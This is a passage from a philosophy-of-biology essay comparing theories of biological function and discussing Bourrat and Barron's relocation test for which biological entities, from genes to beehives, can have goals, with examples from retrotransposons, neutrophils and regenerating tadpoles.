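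The theory oddly implies that the first vessel that usefully pumped blood had no function, because functions depend on past selection. Rama proposes instead that a trait's function comes first and causes selection to favour the trait. He is right about the causal order, since selection can only favour pumping that is already going on. But a defender of the original theory can accept this and still use "function" only for effects with a history of selection. On that view, pumping was already useful in the first heart but became a function only in its descendants' hearts, after selection had favoured it.

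The four conditions concern which organisms had which trait, which left more offspring and why, and none of them involves a goal. If the theory is right, a heart can be for pumping blood even if neither the heart nor the animal has any goals.

### Parts that explain what the whole can do

Cummins thinks that functions belong mainly in explanations of how a system does something, such as how an animal gets oxygen to its muscles, rather than why it has certain parts, such as why animals have hearts. His model is an assembly line. We explain how the line produces a car by saying what each worker and machine can do and how their tasks fit together. A worker may be able to do many things, but their function on the line is whatever we mention in that explanation.

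Cummins defines function as follows. A part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing *F*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do *G*, if and only if:

- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*, and
- *A* adequately explains the capacity of *s* to do *G*, partly by appealing to the capacity of *x* to do *F*.

For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, *G* is carrying materials around the body and *F* is pumping. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* lists directing the flow and diffusing materials as other capacities in the same analysis. Biologists can then explain the heart's capacity to pump by what its valves and muscle can do, and continue until only physics and chemistry remain. Psychologists explain complex abilities by simpler ones in the same way.

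A part can have a function of this kind without being necessary. Each kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though a healthy person could manage with only one. The part also doesn't have to help the organism survive. Cummins says that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly even if flying stopped helping them to survive.

The heart's noise is a harder case for Cummins. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these form a general circulatory noise, which throbs because of the heartbeat. This explanation seems to be an analysis that gives the heart the function of throbbing. Cummins replies that it hardly needs to be an analysis. Breaking a capacity down is worthwhile when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the organisation of the parts explains much of what the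 whole can do. Combining several noises into one takes very little organisation. He accepts that this makes the appropriateness of function talk a matter of degree. He also allows that the noise could have a function in a psychological explanation, for example if babies settled because they heard their mothers' hearts.

A function can meet this requirement without being good for the animal. A cancer spreads through the body in an intricate series of steps, and a biologist can explain its capacity to spread by what each kind of cell involved can do. Those cells then have functions relative to that explanation, even though the spread harms the patient.

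A whole organism has a function in Cummins's sense only when someone is analysing a larger system that contains it, such as a hive, a company or an ecosystem. It also doesn't need to have a goal. Cummins's account therefore helps the organism-only view explain the functions of parts, but doesn't support the claim that wholes have goals.

### Functions that depend on goals

The organisational theory connects functions to the self-maintenance described earlier. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave the standard definition in 2009. A trait has a function if and only if:

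- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system it belongs to,
- that organisation in turn helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
- the system has different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart keeps blood flowing to the organs, and the organs keep the heart alive. The heart's noise normally contributes nothing to this. The first useful heart had a function as soon as it began to pump, because the definition doesn't refer to ancestors. An artificial pump meets the first condition but not the second, since the patient's body doesn't build or repair it. The pump can still have a function in Cummins's sense, which doesn't depend on where a part comes from.

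Cuciniello notes that defenders of the theory also identify an organism's goal with its own existence. On this view, the heart's function is its contribution to the whole animal's goal.

Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, works within this approach but questions how much it can explain by self-maintenance alone. She argues that Peter McLaughlin's earlier version rests on the value judgement that persistence is a living system's only good and only goal. She also thinks that the standard version cannot give a function to the traits that cause a cell to destroy itself (apoptosis). She suggests that a trait can also have a function because it benefits other systems of the same kind. That would be a substantial change, because a trait could then have a function without benefiting the system that has it.

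Boorse made the link between functions and goals most explicit. In his view, a part performs a function when its activity contributes causally to a goal of a goal-directed system that contains it. He took his idea of a goal-directed system from the cybernetic tradition. A system can have many goals, but the ones that matter in physiology are survival and reproduction, and the heart's pumping contributes to both. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, describe their own account as a cousin of "goal theories" like Boorse's.

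The noise usually contributes to neither, but there are exceptions. Cummins mentions Harry Frankfurt and Brian Poole's observation that heart sounds promote health because doctors use them in diagnosis. If a doctor hears a murmur and treats the patient in time, the sound has contributed to the patient's survival. Boorse could say that the sound performed a function on that occasion, but that this is not a standard function of human hearts. A selected-effect theorist can point out that hearts did not evolve to help doctors.

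If Boorse is right, a heart has a function only if the animal, or some other system the heart belongs to, has a goal. So anyone who uses his theory to say what hearts are for must accept that something has goals. The marble in the bowl is a problem for his theory too. If plasticity and persistence are enough for a goal, the marble and the bowl together form a system with the goal of getting the marble to the bottom, and the side of the bowl has the function of guiding it there.

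### A heart that cannot pump

Suppose a baby is born with a heart so malformed that it can't pump, and a machine keeps the baby's blood moving. Most people would say that pumping is still the heart's function and that the heart is failing to perform it.

The selected-effect theory fits this judgement best. This organ's function depends on what earlier hearts did, and it still counts as a heart because of its ancestry and development. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that a device that gets its function from whatever produced it can have that function without being able to perform it. The processes that build such a device sometimes work under abnormal conditions and may give it the wrong structure. Wright's definition gives the same result only if we apply it to hearts in general, because circulation is not a consequence of this particular heart's being there.

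Cummins requires that a part be able to perform its function, so on his definition pumping is not the function of the baby's malformed heart, and the heart doesn't count as a broken pump. A physiologist can still say that it differs from the hearts in a standard analysis of circulation, but Cummins's definition doesn't explain why those hearts should set the norm. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work use both a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal, proper function, and that neither is the one Cummins defined. She thinks the normal notion is useful in physiology even if normal functions depend on past selection and don't themselves cause anything.

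The organisational theory has a similar difficulty. A weak heart still helps to maintain the body, so we can judge it by how much blood the body needs. But a heart that pumps no blood doesn't help to maintain the body, so it fails the first condition. A defender of the theory has to bring in facts about how bodies of this type normally maintain themselves.

Boorse holds that the baby's heart performs no function but is still abnormal, because it contributes far less to survival and reproduction than is typical of hearts in organisms of the same species, sex and age. The weakness of his answer is that a defect shared by nearly everyone would count as normal.

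These theorists call a heart defective when it falls short of a standard based on past selection, typical performance or the needs of the body. None of them means that the heart has tried to pump and failed, and an organ can fall short of a standard without having that standard as a goal.

### Goal talk as shorthand

Biologists often go further than saying what a part is for and speak as if it wanted something. Bourrat and Barron think this can be legitimate, provided that we keep two questions apart. One is whether the thing is a candidate for having a goal, which they decide by the relocation test. The other is whether the explanation mentions goals. If it doesn't, and describes a mechanism step by step instead, they call it algorithmic as opposed to teleonomic. The two questions give four combinations:

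| | Algorithmic explanation | Teleonomic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a candidate for a goal** | The chemical steps of a standard biochemical pathway | A gene has the goal of making copies of itself |
| **A candidate for a goal** | The mechanism by which a bacterium regulates its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |

Bourrat and Barron blame much of the confusion about goals in biology on people moving between these combinations without noticing. A mechanistic explanation of a bacterium, for example, doesn't show that the bacterium has no goals.

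The gene's-eye view of evolution, which Richard Dawkins made famous, is the best-known example of attributing goals to something that is not a candidate for having them. Suppose a gene variant makes an animal help its full brothers and sisters. The animal has *c* fewer offspring as a result, and the sibling it helps has *b* more. A full sibling has a one-half chance of having inherited a copy of the same variant from their parents, so the variant tends to spread if *b*/2 is greater than *c*. In the 1960s, W. D. Hamilton stated the general rule as *rb* > *c*, where *r* measures how closely the two animals are related.

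A biologist can often get the same answer from a calculation that includes only offspring and relatedness, with no desires, as from asking what a gene would do if it wanted to leave as many copies of itself as possible. Evolutionary game theorists do something similar when they treat a mutant strategy as an agent trying, and often failing, to take over a population.

Bourrat and Barron put "the heart is for pumping blood" in the same category as goal talk about genes. Both are brief and leave out the mechanism, but grouping them blurs a difference in whether they are literally true. If the selected-effect theory is right, the sentence about the heart is literally true, because past selection favoured hearts that pumped. "The gene wants to make copies of itself" is literally false if genes have no wants, so it needs an "as if" that the heart sentence doesn't.

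The two claimed benefits of teleonomic explanations, brevity and new hypotheses, both come from leaving out detail. An algorithmic explanation is more precise, but it is limited to what experimenters have discovered. Researchers who assume that a structure is an adaptation for some task can go further, by predicting other properties it should have and looking for them.

Robert Boyle reported asking William Harvey what had led him to think that blood circulates. Harvey pointed to the valves in the veins, which let blood flow towards the heart but not away from it. He thought it unlikely that so many valves had no purpose, and that their most probable purpose was to make blood return to the heart through the veins. Asking what the valves were for helped him find a mechanism, which he then had to establish by other evidence.

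Describing things as if they had goals can also mislead. Bourrat and Barron warn that this shorthand may not work outside the conditions in which people first used it. We can treat a heart as if it had the goal of circulating blood while it is in a body, but not once it has been removed. People may also forget the "as if" and come to believe that the thing really has the goal. Even if they avoid that mistake, they may pick the wrong beneficiary. In the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals behave in certain ways for the good of the group, and critics replied that he had ignored how selection acts on individuals.

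The belief that worker honey bees exist to serve their queen was a similar mistake. Workers feed the queen and raise her offspring, but they also decide much of what she does. They build the comb, and the size of each cell determines whether she lays an egg that will become a female or a male. They choose which larvae to raise as new queens. A biologist who assumed that workers serve the queen would have had little reason to ask whether they control her.

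Goal talk about genes helped to reveal part of the workers' control in honey bee hives, which earlier goal talk had hidden. A queen mates with many males, so most of the workers in a hive are half-sisters. A worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (*r* = 1/4) than to the sons of a half-sister (*r* = 1/8). If we treat the worker's genes as trying to spread, we should expect her to prevent most other workers from breeding. Francis Ratnieks made this prediction in the 1980s, and it led to an experiment in which he and Kirk Visscher found that workers destroyed eggs laid by other workers much faster than eggs laid by the queen. This goal talk was better than the earlier kind because it came with a calculation that could turn out to be wrong.

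### From "it has a function" to "it has no goal"

The organism-only view holds that cells and brains have functions but no goals. That they have functions doesn't entail that they lack goals. The workers on Cummins's assembly line have functions, but they also have goals, such as getting home in time for dinner. A worker bee has a function in her colony and is also a whole organism, so defenders of the view can't say that having a function rules out having goals.

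A function and a goal can coincide. Okasha notes that if a bird dances to attract mates, it makes almost no difference whether we call attracting mates the function of the dance or its goal. None of the theories of function contains a condition that excludes goals. On Boorse's theory, a part of one goal-directed system may itself be a goal-directed system, with parts that serve its own goals.

A more modest argument is that we have no reason to attribute a goal to a part if its function and mechanism explain everything it does. This is plausible for the heart. When more blood flows into it, the muscle stretches and contracts more strongly, so the heart pumps out the extra blood. Physiologists have shown that it does this even outside the body, if they keep it supplied with fluid and oxygen. The heart therefore compensates for a disturbance by itself, but the stretching of the muscle explains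 how, and compensation alone would not mean it has a goal.

But the same argument would also rule out goals in whole organisms. Receptors, CheY and motors explain how *E. coli* finds food, and past selection explains why it has them. If a complete mechanism and a history of selection rule out a goal in the heart, they rule one out in the bacterium too. Anyone who thinks only whole organisms have goals needs a relevant difference between the heart and the bacterium. It isn't enough that the heart has a function, because lacking a function wouldn't give the bacterium a goal.

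Bourrat and Barron rightly warn against mistaking a property of the whole for a property of the part, which they call a form of the metonymic fallacy. If an animal is trying to stay alive, it doesn't follow that its liver is. But someone who ascribes a goal to a part commits this fallacy only if the goal belongs to the whole alone, and that has to be shown separately.

The reasons are likely to differ from one kind of part to another. Antlers don't do anything, so they can't have goals. A heart does something, but it's unclear what goal it could have that the animal's needs don't already account for. A white blood cell is a harder case. Okasha observes that when an organism's behaviour has a goal, we can usually restate it as the organism's goal. For example, if the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then that is also the swallow's goal. We can't generally do this with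 processes inside an organism. But a white blood cell's pursuit of a bacterium looks like behaviour, and it is natural to restate its goal as the cell's. This is only evidence about how we speak, but it suggests that the parts of organisms are too varied for one argument to cover them all.

Bourrat and Barron argue that hearts lack goals because a heart can't keep itself going without the right connections to the rest of the body, not because hearts have functions. Many cells are better able than hearts to keep themselves going.

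## A test for which levels of life can have goals

A heart soon dies if it loses its connection to the blood vessels, whereas a bacterium that a current sweeps across a pond usually carries on as before. Bourrat and Barron base a thought experiment on this difference, the relocation test, and apply it to everything from genes to beehives:

1. Fix the thing's normal environment, meaning whatever it usually exchanges matter, energy or information with as it works.
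2. Imagine taking the thing out of its place and putting it down at random somewhere in that environment.
3. Ask whether it would keep itself going for some time and reproduce, without anyone fitting it into a particular position.

Every living thing needs resources, so needing them doesn't count against having goals. A bacterium can find food in many parts of a pond, whereas a heart gets enough oxygen only if it is connected to the right vessels. Bourrat and Barron think that when something can survive only in a particular position, as a heart does, any goal belongs to the larger system around it.

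Passing the test makes something only a candidate for having goals. The test has a low bar so that it can be applied without deciding whether a bacterium, say, represents the state it is heading for, or whether representing anything takes a nervous system. It also covers only the goals of survival and reproduction, because an animal's other goals depend on the time span considered. A cheetah may be trying to catch a gazelle over the next minute and to raise cubs over the next year. So a salmon's passing the test doesn't show that it has the goal of reaching its home stream, or any goal at all.

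### From genes to beehives

The table gives Bourrat and Barron's verdicts, starting with the smallest things. A retrotransposon is a stretch of DNA that can copy itself into new places in the genome. It is autonomous if it codes for the proteins that do this, and non-autonomous if it has to use proteins from another retrotransposon.

| Level | What happens after a random move | Candidate for having goals? |
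|---|---|---|
| Gene | The cell usually doesn't copy it, because it lacks an origin of replication (a site where copying can begin). Outside the nucleus, the cell may also break it down as foreign DNA. | No |
| Chromosome | It has origins of replication, so the cell can copy it inside the nucleus but not outside. | Only in a limited sense, within the nucleus |
| Autonomous retrotransposon | It can persist and multiply in the cell with the help of its own proteins. | Yes, within a cell |
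| Non-autonomous retrotransposon | It multiplies only if other retrotransposons supply the proteins. | Only where those proteins are present |
| Cell | Free-living cells carry on. Many cells from a body survive a move within it and some divide, but long motor neurons soon die. | Yes, for many cells |
| Tissue | A skin graft dies without enough blood vessels to support it. Very small grafts, and grafts in small animals, need this less. | Usually not |
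| Organ | It fails unless someone carefully reconnects it to the body's other systems. | Usually not |
| Whole organism | Most animals, plants and fungi can survive and reproduce for a time. | Yes, in most cases |
| Honey bee colony | Beekeepers routinely move whole hives, and the colonies go on growing and reproducing. | Yes |

Retrotransposons are the most surprising candidates, because they are pieces of DNA just as genes are. Reyes‐Barragán (2026), in *Quantitative Control of Transposable Elements*, explains that the only autonomous kind still active in humans is LINE-1, which makes up about 17% of our DNA. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes how elements of this kind multiply:

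1. The cell copies the element's DNA into RNA.
2. The RNA leaves the nucleus, and the cell uses it to make a couple of proteins.
3. These proteins attach to the same RNA and carry it back into the nucleus.
4. They cut a chromosome and build a DNA copy of the RNA into it.

The original stays where it was, so the genome gains a copy. According to *Regulation and function of transposable elements in cancer genomes*, this produces a new LINE-1 insertion in about one in 63 live births. Another family of elements, called Alu, can't make the proteins it needs to copy itself, so it uses LINE-1's. An Alu element therefore passes the test only in cells where LINE-1 is active.

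The verdict is generous even for LINE-1, because more than 99.9% of LINE-1 sequences are too damaged to move. An average human genome has only 80 to 100 working ones. An element's position also matters. Reyes‐Barragán notes that only a few are active in any given cell, because the cell packs much of its DNA in a way that keeps them silent. An element that landed at random would often end up in such a region, but it doesn't need one exact spot. In the 1990s, researchers put LINE-1 elements on small rings of DNA and added them to cultured human cells, and the elements copied themselves into the cells' chromosomes.

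### Organoids and cultured meat

An organoid is a small structure that grows from stem cells in a dish and organises itself to resemble part of an organ. Bourrat and Barron argue that organoids and cultured meat fail the test, just as ordinary organs and tissues do, even though they can live and grow outside a body. If we choose the laboratory as the environment, we have to imagine putting them anywhere in it, and they would soon die on a shelf or in a cupboard.

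This reply counts against their verdict on cells, because cultured animal cells also need warmth and a carefully mixed liquid, and would die on the shelf too. Yet Bourrat and Barron say cells can survive a move, citing the many that grow well in a gel. If growing in a dish counts in favour of cells, it should also count in favour of organoids. Some organoids even multiply, in that researchers can break up a gut organoid and grow new ones from the pieces.

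It would be more consistent to ignore what happens in dishes and ask only how cells fare when they move around inside the body, their normal environment. The case for cells would then be narrower, but still better than the case for organs.

### How much depends on the environment

Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary, and compare it to the reference-class problem in probability. A woman's chance of dying this year depends on whether we count her as a forty-year-old, a smoker or a mountaineer, and nobody has found a general rule for choosing. Their verdict on chromosomes depends on the choice of environment, since a chromosome passes the test in the nucleus but fails it in the cell as a whole.

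If we could choose any environment, we could get almost any result from the test. If the environment is the whole surface of the Earth, a cheetah fails because it will probably land in the sea. If it is the space a heart normally occupies, with the vessels already attached, the heart can at least keep itself going. Requiring a "normal" environment rules out the first choice, but it's less clear that it rules out the second, because a heart normally exchanges blood with those vessels.

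Trees show that "a particular position" is vague as well. An oak that lands on its side in a wood, with its roots in the air, will die unless someone plants it upright. A defender of the test can say that most of the wood has suitable soil, so the oak needs a certain kind of place rather than one specific place. That seems right, but a kidney could also work in more than one place. Surgeons usually put a transplanted kidney low in the abdomen, away from the normal site, and connect it to the vessels there.

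Bourrat and Barron consider using one very broad environment for everything, which would allow fair comparisons between different kinds of thing. They suspect this isn't feasible, so they use the environments biologists ordinarily have in mind instead. This is reasonable for a rule of thumb, but it means the test can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about a thing's normal surroundings.

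We can be more confident in how the test ranks things than in its verdicts on which of them are candidates for having goals. Suppose we gradually widen the area in which a thing might land, starting from its usual position. A heart fails almost immediately, a chromosome fails when the area extends beyond the nucleus, and many body cells fail when it extends beyond the body. A free-living bacterium can cope with a much larger area. We can agree on this order without agreeing where to draw the line between candidates and the rest. But the order is of limited use to someone who thinks that only whole organisms have goals, because they need a line that separates whole organisms from everything else.

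### Organisms that seem to fail

Some whole organisms don't seem to pass the test. Godfrey-Smith (2018) notes in *Individuals* that in a honey bee colony the queen and the drones reproduce while the workers do not. A worker on her own can feed herself for a while, but she won't found a colony. A mule can look after itself for decades but is almost always sterile. If the test requires reproduction, neither the worker nor the mule is a candidate for having goals.

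Bourrat and Barron don't discuss these cases, and their wording varies. In one place they say that a thing is a candidate if it can maintain itself. In their summary they add that it must also be able to reproduce, and in discussing organoids they say it must reproduce "where applicable". This last version is the most sensible, because it lets in mules and probably worker bees. It still excludes hearts, which can't keep themselves going after a random move.

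They could instead accept that the worker bee fails the test and say that the goals belong to her colony. But a worker searches for flowers and finds her way home after wind blows her off course. Solitary bees do the same, so it would be odd to count a solitary bee as a candidate but not the worker.

Newborn mammals fail for a different reason. A newborn mouse alone in a field soon dies of cold or hunger. It depends on milk and warmth, but these are resources that other animals besides its mother can provide, and laboratory staff often give pups to foster mothers. A newborn kangaroo is a harder case because it stays attached to one teat in its mother's pouch for weeks, much as an organ stays attached to its blood supply.

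The best reply is to judge an animal over its whole life. The newborn kangaroo will later be able to look after itself, whereas a heart never becomes independent. The drawback is that whether something is a candidate now depends partly on what it will become.

Obligate parasites, which can't live without a host, are easier to deal with. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested, so it dies in a field or a pond. But its normal environment is the inside of another animal, just as a retrotransposon's is the inside of a cell. Parasitologists have moved adult tapeworms from one rat's intestine to another's, and the worms went on living and producing eggs.

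### Whether having a goal requires offspring

The mule raises the question of why reproduction should matter to having goals. Godfrey-Smith describes a *metabolic* view of organisms which, like the organisational approach, emphasises that the parts work together to maintain the whole. Such an organism might live indefinitely without reproducing. Rosslenbroich and colleagues also don't mention reproduction when they describe the most basic level of agency.

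Some real organisms may not reproduce as wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* discusses Godfrey-Smith's example of the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which houses light-producing bacteria. On the metabolic view, the squid and its bacteria may together count as one organism. But young squid pick up their bacteria from the sea, so the combination has no parents, although the squid and the bacteria each do.

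Other things multiply without maintaining themselves. Bourrat and Barron exclude a gene that has strayed out of the nucleus partly because nothing there would repair it. But a LINE-1 element also relies on the cell for repair, and it passes the test only because it can make more copies of itself. A prion is an even clearer example. It is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type misfold, and it does nothing to preserve itself. Godfrey-Smith doubts that prions really reproduce, but if they do, they come uncomfortably close to passing the test.

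The paper *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* takes the opposite view. It says that every organism's top-level goal is lifetime reproductive success, because natural selection has given organisms an inherited drive towards it. If so, reproduction is highly relevant. But having a goal doesn't require being able to achieve it. A mule could inherit the drive from its parents without being able to have foals, just as a salmon can head for a stream that has dried up.

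Bourrat and Barron say that their test resembles established tests for units of selection, the things on which natural selection acts. This helps to explain why they include reproduction, but it also suggests that they are partly measuring whether something can evolve, which is a different question from whether it pursues goals. They could reply that reproduction is good evidence of goals because evolution builds the equipment for pursuing them. But evolution builds that equipment over many generations of a lineage, and an individual can inherit it without being able to reproduce.

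So reproduction helps explain how things with goals came about, but it is a poor condition for having goals. If Bourrat and Barron dropped it and relied on self-maintenance, most of their conclusions would stay the same. Cells, organisms and colonies would still pass the test, but retrotransposons would no longer have a good claim to having goals.

### When the machinery belongs to something else

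Retrotransposons also raise the question of how much a thing can depend on other systems and still be an agent. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer, which is useful here:

- *Simple* reproducers, such as bacteria, have their own machinery for reproducing, though they still need suitable conditions.
- *Collective* reproducers, such as animals, consist of smaller things that can reproduce, in this case cells.
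- *Scaffolded* reproducers, such as genes and viruses, can reproduce only by using machinery outside themselves.

He stresses that the boundaries are blurred. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, fall somewhere between simple and scaffolded reproducers. They descend from free-living bacteria and still multiply partly on their own schedule, but they have lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus.

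LINE-1 belongs with genes and viruses on this classification, even though biologists call it autonomous. It provides the proteins that cut the chromosome and make the DNA copy, but it needs the cell's enzymes to make its RNA and the cell's ribosomes to make its proteins. *RNase H2, mutated in Aicardi‐Goutières syndrome, promotes LINE‐1 retrotransposition* reports that LINE-1 also relies on the cell's RNase H2, probably to break down the RNA after the DNA copy is made. Other researchers, however, have reported that this enzyme inhibits LINE-1.

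The essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* extends the idea from reproduction to agency. It defines a scaffolded agent as something that can achieve its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that isn't its own. A person who needs a hammer doesn't qualify, because they can go and look for one, and their hands and brain let them use many tools for many purposes. A virus, by contrast, has to drift until it happens to meet the right kind of cell. The essay leaves open whether such a thing should be called an agent, and offers "optimizer" as a less committal word.

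The answer seems to depend on what kind of machinery the thing lacks. A newly hatched cuckoo depends on its foster parents for food and warmth, but while still blind and featherless, it pushes their eggs out of the nest and tries again if one rolls back in. A patient on a ventilator would die if someone moved them away from the machine, but they can still want to see their children. Depending on others limits what the cuckoo and the patient can do, but both still have their own means of noticing how things are and responding.

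A drifting virus or an isolated gene has almost no machinery of its own for pursuing a goal. When a virus particle misses a cell, nothing in the particle changes to make the next encounter more likely. So dependence on another system's machinery doesn't by itself rule out agency, but it probably does when that machinery includes whatever would pursue the goal. The relocation test doesn't distinguish between these kinds of dependence, so failing it is weak evidence that something has no goals.

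*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) reviews Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. In his review, Dennett defends treating genes as agents of a sort. Godfrey-Smith distrusts this way of talking and thinks biologists can simply ask what would happen to a mutation if it appeared in a given population. Dennett replies that such talk is everywhere in evolutionary biology and that the book gives no examples of it misleading researchers. He also rejects a sharp line between real and "as if" agents, as he later did with Levin.

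He is right that there will be borderline cases, and mitochondria may be among them. But other cases can still be clear either way, and a gene that can do nothing when its copying goes wrong seems clearly to lack goals. Most cells in an animal's body are much better equipped than such a gene. Godfrey-Smith counts cells as simple reproducers because their machinery for dividing is inside them, although the evolution of multicellular bodies has largely suppressed competition between them.

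## Cells inside a body

An animal's cells descend from cells that lived alone, and they still have many of the same features, including receptors, a metabolism and sometimes the ability to crawl. Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett argue that these cells have goals too. They compare today's biologists to the behaviourists, psychologists who tried to explain what people do without mentioning beliefs or desires. Levin and Dennett think behaviourism kept psychologists from useful hypotheses, and that biologists who allow only "as if" goals in cells are making the same mistake.

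*Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020) briefly summarizes an essay which argues that cells can take in information and respond to it, and that anyone who wants to grow an organ will do better by using this ability than by trying to control every detail. The summary quotes the essay as calling cells "idiot savants" with amazing talents and no insight into them.

### Goals of different sizes

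Levin and Resnik take their definition of intelligence from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described it as the ability to reach the same end by different means. James compared iron filings with Romeo. If a card separates the filings from a magnet, they press against the card and stay there, whereas Romeo finds another way to reach Juliet if a wall separates them.

Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees. Levin and Resnik count persistence and plasticity as its lowest form, so a thermostat has a little intelligence and a piece of granite has none. Higher up their scale, a system can reach the same goal in several ways, learns from experience or makes plans. At the top, it can reason and make moral judgements.

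Levin and Dennett also think that a whole can have goals on a larger scale than its parts do. Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020) quotes them as saying that a single cell's goals are about the size of the cell. For example, it may keep its own acidity within limits. Tissues and animals can have bigger goals. When a salamander loses a leg, the cells at the stump build a new one and stop when it is complete, although the leg is much larger than any of them. Levin and Resnik call the region of space and time that a system's goals can cover its "cognitive light cone".

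Levin's *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) proposes that evolution enlarged these goals gradually, starting with cells that kept their own internal conditions steady and later adding memory, anticipation and goals for the whole body. Levin also told Scientific American that he suspects cognition began when cells first cooperated to build bodies, and that brains later made it faster.

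How far this conflicts with the organism-only view depends on what a goal is. For Levin and Resnik, a system has a goal whenever the tools of control theory or behavioural science help to predict and control it. A defender of the organism-only view can agree that these tools work on cells and still treat talk of cells' goals as shorthand. Levin and Resnik would probably reply that we have no better test for goals in animals. But a thermostat also passes their test, so passing it can't show that cells have goals in any sense that thermostats don't. Showing that would take further experimental evidence, such as cells switching to a new route when the usual one fails, or a stored state that represents the end result.

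### A white blood cell and a bacterium

In the late 1950s David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a human neutrophil, a common type of white blood cell that eats bacteria. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, describes how the neutrophil crawls between red blood cells after a single *Staphylococcus* bacterium, which zigzags ahead until the neutrophil catches and engulfs it. Ball finds it almost impossible to watch the film without seeing a predator and its prey.

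Part of that impression is certainly wrong. *Staphylococcus* can't swim, so the bacterium isn't trying to escape, and its zigzags come from the movement of the fluid and cells around it. The neutrophil really does follow the bacterium, though, and biologists can explain how:

1. Bacteria release short pieces of protein that carry a chemical mark, called a formyl group, at one end.
2. Receptors all over the neutrophil's surface bind these pieces, and more of them do so on the side nearer the bacterium.
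3. On that side, the receptors set off reactions that make protein filaments grow and push the membrane forward. Other filaments pull in the rear.
4. When the bacterium moves, a different part of the surface receives the most pieces, and the cell turns that way.

*E. coli* compares the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a moment ago, whereas a neutrophil is big enough to compare the concentrations at its two sides. We can predict the neutrophil's chase from its mechanism without referring to a goal, but we can predict *E. coli*'s movement toward food the same way. Levin and Resnik point out that chemistry also underlies everything people do, so finding the chemistry can't by itself show that there is no goal.

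The film is weak evidence by Levin and Resnik's own standard, though, because they say that researchers must show a system's abilities by interfering with it and can't infer them just from watching. Bryan Heit and colleagues did interfere in 2002, when they placed human neutrophils between two chemicals that attract them. One was a signal that the body's own cells release to attract neutrophils, and the other was a formylated peptide of the kind bacteria release. The neutrophils mostly went towards the bacterial signal. This makes sense for a cell that has to follow the body's signals out of the blood and then find the bacteria. On a mechanistic account, neutrophils prefer the bacterial signal because one signalling pathway inside them suppresses another, and the researchers found evidence of this.

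Defenders of the organism-only view can give a better reply than "it's only chemistry": the body benefits when a neutrophil catches a bacterium, while the neutrophil gains very little. An amoeba gets a meal from a bacterium, but a neutrophil can't divide, lives for a few days at most, and often dies soon after eating bacteria. If goals depend on self-maintenance, as they do on the organisational approach, catching the bacterium looks like a goal of the body, because the body is what it helps to maintain.

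But a worker honey bee that stings a mammal usually dies, and the benefit goes to her colony. We still say the bee was trying to sting the intruder. Who benefits from a behaviour tells us about its function, but may not tell us whose goal it serves. The machinery that a neutrophil uses to compare its two sides and change direction is all inside the cell.

If having that machinery is enough for a goal, even part of a cell may have one. In the 1980s researchers gently heated neutrophils until pieces without a nucleus broke off, and these pieces could still crawl towards chemicals and engulf particles. If it seems absurd to say that a fragment has a goal, that is a reason to require some self-maintenance as well. A whole neutrophil meets that requirement better than a fragment does, because it repairs itself and makes new proteins throughout its life.

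### Newt kidneys with giant cells

The film shows a single cell, but Levin's more ambitious claims are about groups of cells. One of his favourite cases comes from the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser, who in the 1940s studied newts and salamanders with unusual numbers of chromosomes. Cells with extra sets of chromosomes are larger than normal, but the animals grew to about the usual size because they had fewer cells.

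Levin's *Bioelectric networks* (2023) focuses on the small tubes in the kidney. In a normal newt, several cells form a ring around the channel of each tube. In newts with enlarged cells, fewer cells formed the ring, and the tube stayed the same size. When the cells were huge, a single cell bent around on itself to enclose the channel.

Cells normally form the tube by cooperating with their neighbours, but the largest cells form it by bending their internal skeleton. Levin sees this as reaching the same end by different means, and concludes that the large-scale outcome controls which small-scale mechanism the cells use.

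On a purely mechanistic account, nothing in the tissue would have to represent the correct width of the kidney channel. If extra chromosomes don't change the size of the egg, an embryo with larger cells divides its material into fewer pieces, leaving about the same amount for each organ. A kidney cell also has one face that lines the channel and others that stick to neighbouring cells. If fluid pressure and tension set the width of the channel, small cells will settle into a ring, and a very large cell may close the ring by sticking to itself.

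This is only a sketch, and its defenders would have to show that the forces produce the right width. One could test it by changing the pressure in a growing tube. If the tube settled at a new width, ordinary forces would probably be enough to explain its size. If the cells changed their number or shape until the old width returned, the case for some kind of target would be stronger. Fankhauser's animals reached the same result despite a large and unusual disturbance, but that doesn't establish which explanation is right.

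### Tadpoles that correct their faces

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin published an experiment on the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. They disturbed the development of embryos so that the tadpoles had misshapen faces, with organs in the wrong places. They then measured the shape and position of the parts of the face as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months, the jaws and the arches that support the gills became much more normal. Misplaced parts moved in directions that the same parts don't take in ordinary tadpoles.

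*Bioelectric networks* emphasises that the organs take new paths and travel as far as needed to produce a normal frog's face. The result counts against the simplest mechanistic account, in which every organ follows a fixed instruction, such as moving a certain distance forwards. If that were so, an organ that started in the wrong place would also finish in the wrong place.

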